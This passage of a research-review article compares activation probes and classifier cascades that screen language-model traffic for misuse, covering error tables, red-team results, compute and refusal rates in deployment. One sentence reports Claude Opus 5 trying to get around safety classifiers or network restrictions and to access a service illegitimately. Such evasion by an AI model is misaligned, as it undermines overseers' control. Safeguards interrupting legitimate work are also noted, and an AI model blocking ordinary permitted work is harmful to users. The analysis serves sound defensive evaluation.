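| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
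| Hard negatives, short | 11.4 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 8.2 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn | 63.3 | 35.9 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten by a model | 47.6 | 43.4 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 20.6 |

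The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that attention causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but in these results the attention probe raised none there. The maximum probe did raise too many false alarms, although a threshold chosen with long prompts in mind might have reduced them.

The selected probe solved most of the long-prompt problem without training on any long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, so the expensive data would have improved results only slightly. On nine public datasets where training and test data matched, the plain attention probe did best, with a median AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.951 for logistic regression. The windowed maximum therefore helps mainly when prompts are longer than those used in training.

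Multi-turn attacks remained hard for the probe, perhaps because it was trained on only 41 of them. All the multi-turn rates are multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably had 61 conversations, of which the selected probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12. Every method did poorly on hard negatives, and the comparison there is based on few cases.

Kramár and colleagues also combine these rates into a single weighted error, which was 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Flash. Applying the stated weights to the published rates gives higher errors, about 4.2% and 3.1%, but Flash's is still lower. The paper's claim that one of its probes outperforms every language model therefore does not match its table. The probes did come close to Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

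### Choosing among random seeds

A probe with several layers of weights can turn out differently depending on its random starting point. For each kind of probe, Kramár and colleagues trained from 100 starting points, or seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest validation error.

Selecting a seed helped less than choosing a good design. The selected seed lowered the weighted test error relative to the median seed by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, and by 0.3 points for the median design. With median seeds, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe.

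The seed with the lowest validation error was often far from the best available. For one design, selection reduced the test error from 7.6% to 4.5%, but another of the 100 seeds would have reached 2.2%. For a different design, selection made the result slightly worse. The validation data contained no long prompts, so validation error didn't measure how well each seed handled them. Adding a few long prompts to the validation set would take much less compute than training on them.

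AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, searched about 2,500 probe designs and independently found versions of the maximum. Its final design did about as well as the selected probe, at 2.5%. But the search used some errors on long prompts as feedback, so the design's success on long prompts is weaker evidence that it generalizes from short ones.

### The Gemini cascade

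The best results came from a cascade that sends the language model only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds.

A cascade can make fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. Suppose a probe ranks ten prompts by score. The lowest five are harmless and the highest three are attacks, but of the middle two, the attack scores lower than the harmless prompt. Any single threshold on the probe's score therefore makes at least one error. The language model classifies the middle two correctly, but it flags one of the five harmless prompts and misses one of the three attacks. A cascade that sends only the middle two to the language model makes no errors and calls it twice instead of ten times.

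Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by first assigning every prompt to the language model, then moving prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking. At each step they moved the prompts that added the least error per language model call avoided. The error can fall as prompts move, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

The cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The savings are clearer than the reduction in error, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The paper gives two rates for how often the lowest-error cascade calls Flash, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If cost is proportional to the number of calls, a cost of one fiftieth implies a rate of 2%, and a rate of 8% implies a cost of about one twelfth. Both reported rates come from the test mix, so the rate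 in real traffic could be quite different.

### Anthropic's all-layer probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Claude models against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe, the original version of the CC++ probes described earlier, reads both the prompt and the model's reply, and joins the activations of every layer into one long vector. In the paper's example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

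Each label covers a whole exchange, both the conversation and the reply. The exchanges are synthetic, written from a document that defines which content is allowed. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 estimated the probability that each exchange was harmful, and the probe learned to match these probabilities. Using the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that more did not help, but they do not say how many exchanges they used.

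Training a probe with a single label for a whole exchange can lead it to flag the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Cunningham and colleagues had to prevent this, as Ant Group did, and made two changes to the training.

1. They averaged the score before the sigmoid over the last 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$. In use, they replaced this with a running average that needs only one stored number.
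2. They weighted the loss at each position by $w_t = e^{\bar z_t} / \sum_s e^{\bar z_s}$, so positions that already look harmful count most.

For example, suppose the smoothed scores at three positions are −3, −3 and +3. The weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

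If the exchange is harmful, the new loss is almost zero, so the probe can keep giving the opening a low score. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end adds nearly three times as much to the loss as it would with equal weights. This matches how the probe is used, since one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public dataset. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers, or that lacked the smoothing or the weighting, did worse. However, the all-layer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

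The two labs' designs also led to different ways of handling training data. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which makes it fast to try new probes. Cunningham and colleagues recompute activations during training, because saving and loading them for all layers takes longer than recomputing them.

### Refusals and cost in real traffic

Anthropic's final system is also a cascade, but a high probe score never blocks a reply by itself. It sends the exchange to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the decision uses both scores:

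$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining them helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Of all exchanges, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but these are different measurements. The 0.38%, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The newer paper's own comparison shows a much smaller improvement.

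| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe system had a lower refusal rate than the previous generation but a higher rate than the two systems in between. These rates were measured in different periods and partly on different models.

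The reduction in compute is much clearer. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first read all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 23% of the cascade's 27.8%, or 6.4%. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier instead of about 10% reduces that to 3.5%, the reported figure.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, and determined attackers still get past defenses of this kind. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Because they found only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, a range that includes the rates for all four systems.

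### Probes in other 2026 documents

Later documents show that probes have spread to more models, but give much less detail about the probes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for sensitive domains, newly added to the two larger models, Sol and Terra. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the system pauses the reply while a separate check runs, which would make it another cascade.

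OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This figure covers all the cyber safeguards together, and it isn't a detection rate because the additional blocks can include false alarms. The card acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

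OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built on these classifiers for its next model. It warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It gives no error rates or training data for the classifiers. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, but those figures measure the models' own refusals, not the classifiers' performance.

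Anthropic has extended its probes from weapons to cybersecurity. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that probes monitor three categories of cyber use and that only vetted partners can use the model. For the later Claude Opus 5, NeuralTrust describes the same arrangement as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where a probe screens all traffic and a trained language model reviews flagged conversations.

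In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the rate at which Opus 5's safeguards trigger fell from 42% to 5% on the FrontierBench benchmark, and that Anthropic claims the classifiers will trigger 85% less often. Better classifiers may explain only part of this, because Anthropic also changed what counts as a violation. The new rules allow users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. Flagging a request that violated the old rules can therefore be a false alarm under the new ones, and a probe trained on the old labels would need updated labels.

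### What the deployment data leaves out

In a month of Anthropic's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. The paper does not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. The false alarm rate for biologists and chemists could be much higher, especially since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Misses are much harder to count, because nobody reviews most of the traffic that a monitor lets through. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random exchanges that the system had passed and found nothing harmful. As many as about 300 in a million passed exchanges could still be harmful. The system flags only 500 in a million, so the reviewers could not rule out that it misses much of the harm. Paid attackers provide some evidence about misses, but only for the attacks they try, and their success rate is not the miss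 rate in ordinary use.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research newsletter, points out that these probes also look for misuse by users. Neither paper tests them on a model that misbehaves by itself, and the same difficulty with misses would apply to such a model. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, a rate that excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

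Outside researchers can't check most of this, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic published the prompts behind its results. They can't run a text-only baseline, look for false alarms triggered by keywords, or search the test set for near-copies of training examples. Such copies are a risk even in careful work. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks contained a request that was also in the training data, and removed those attacks from the test set.
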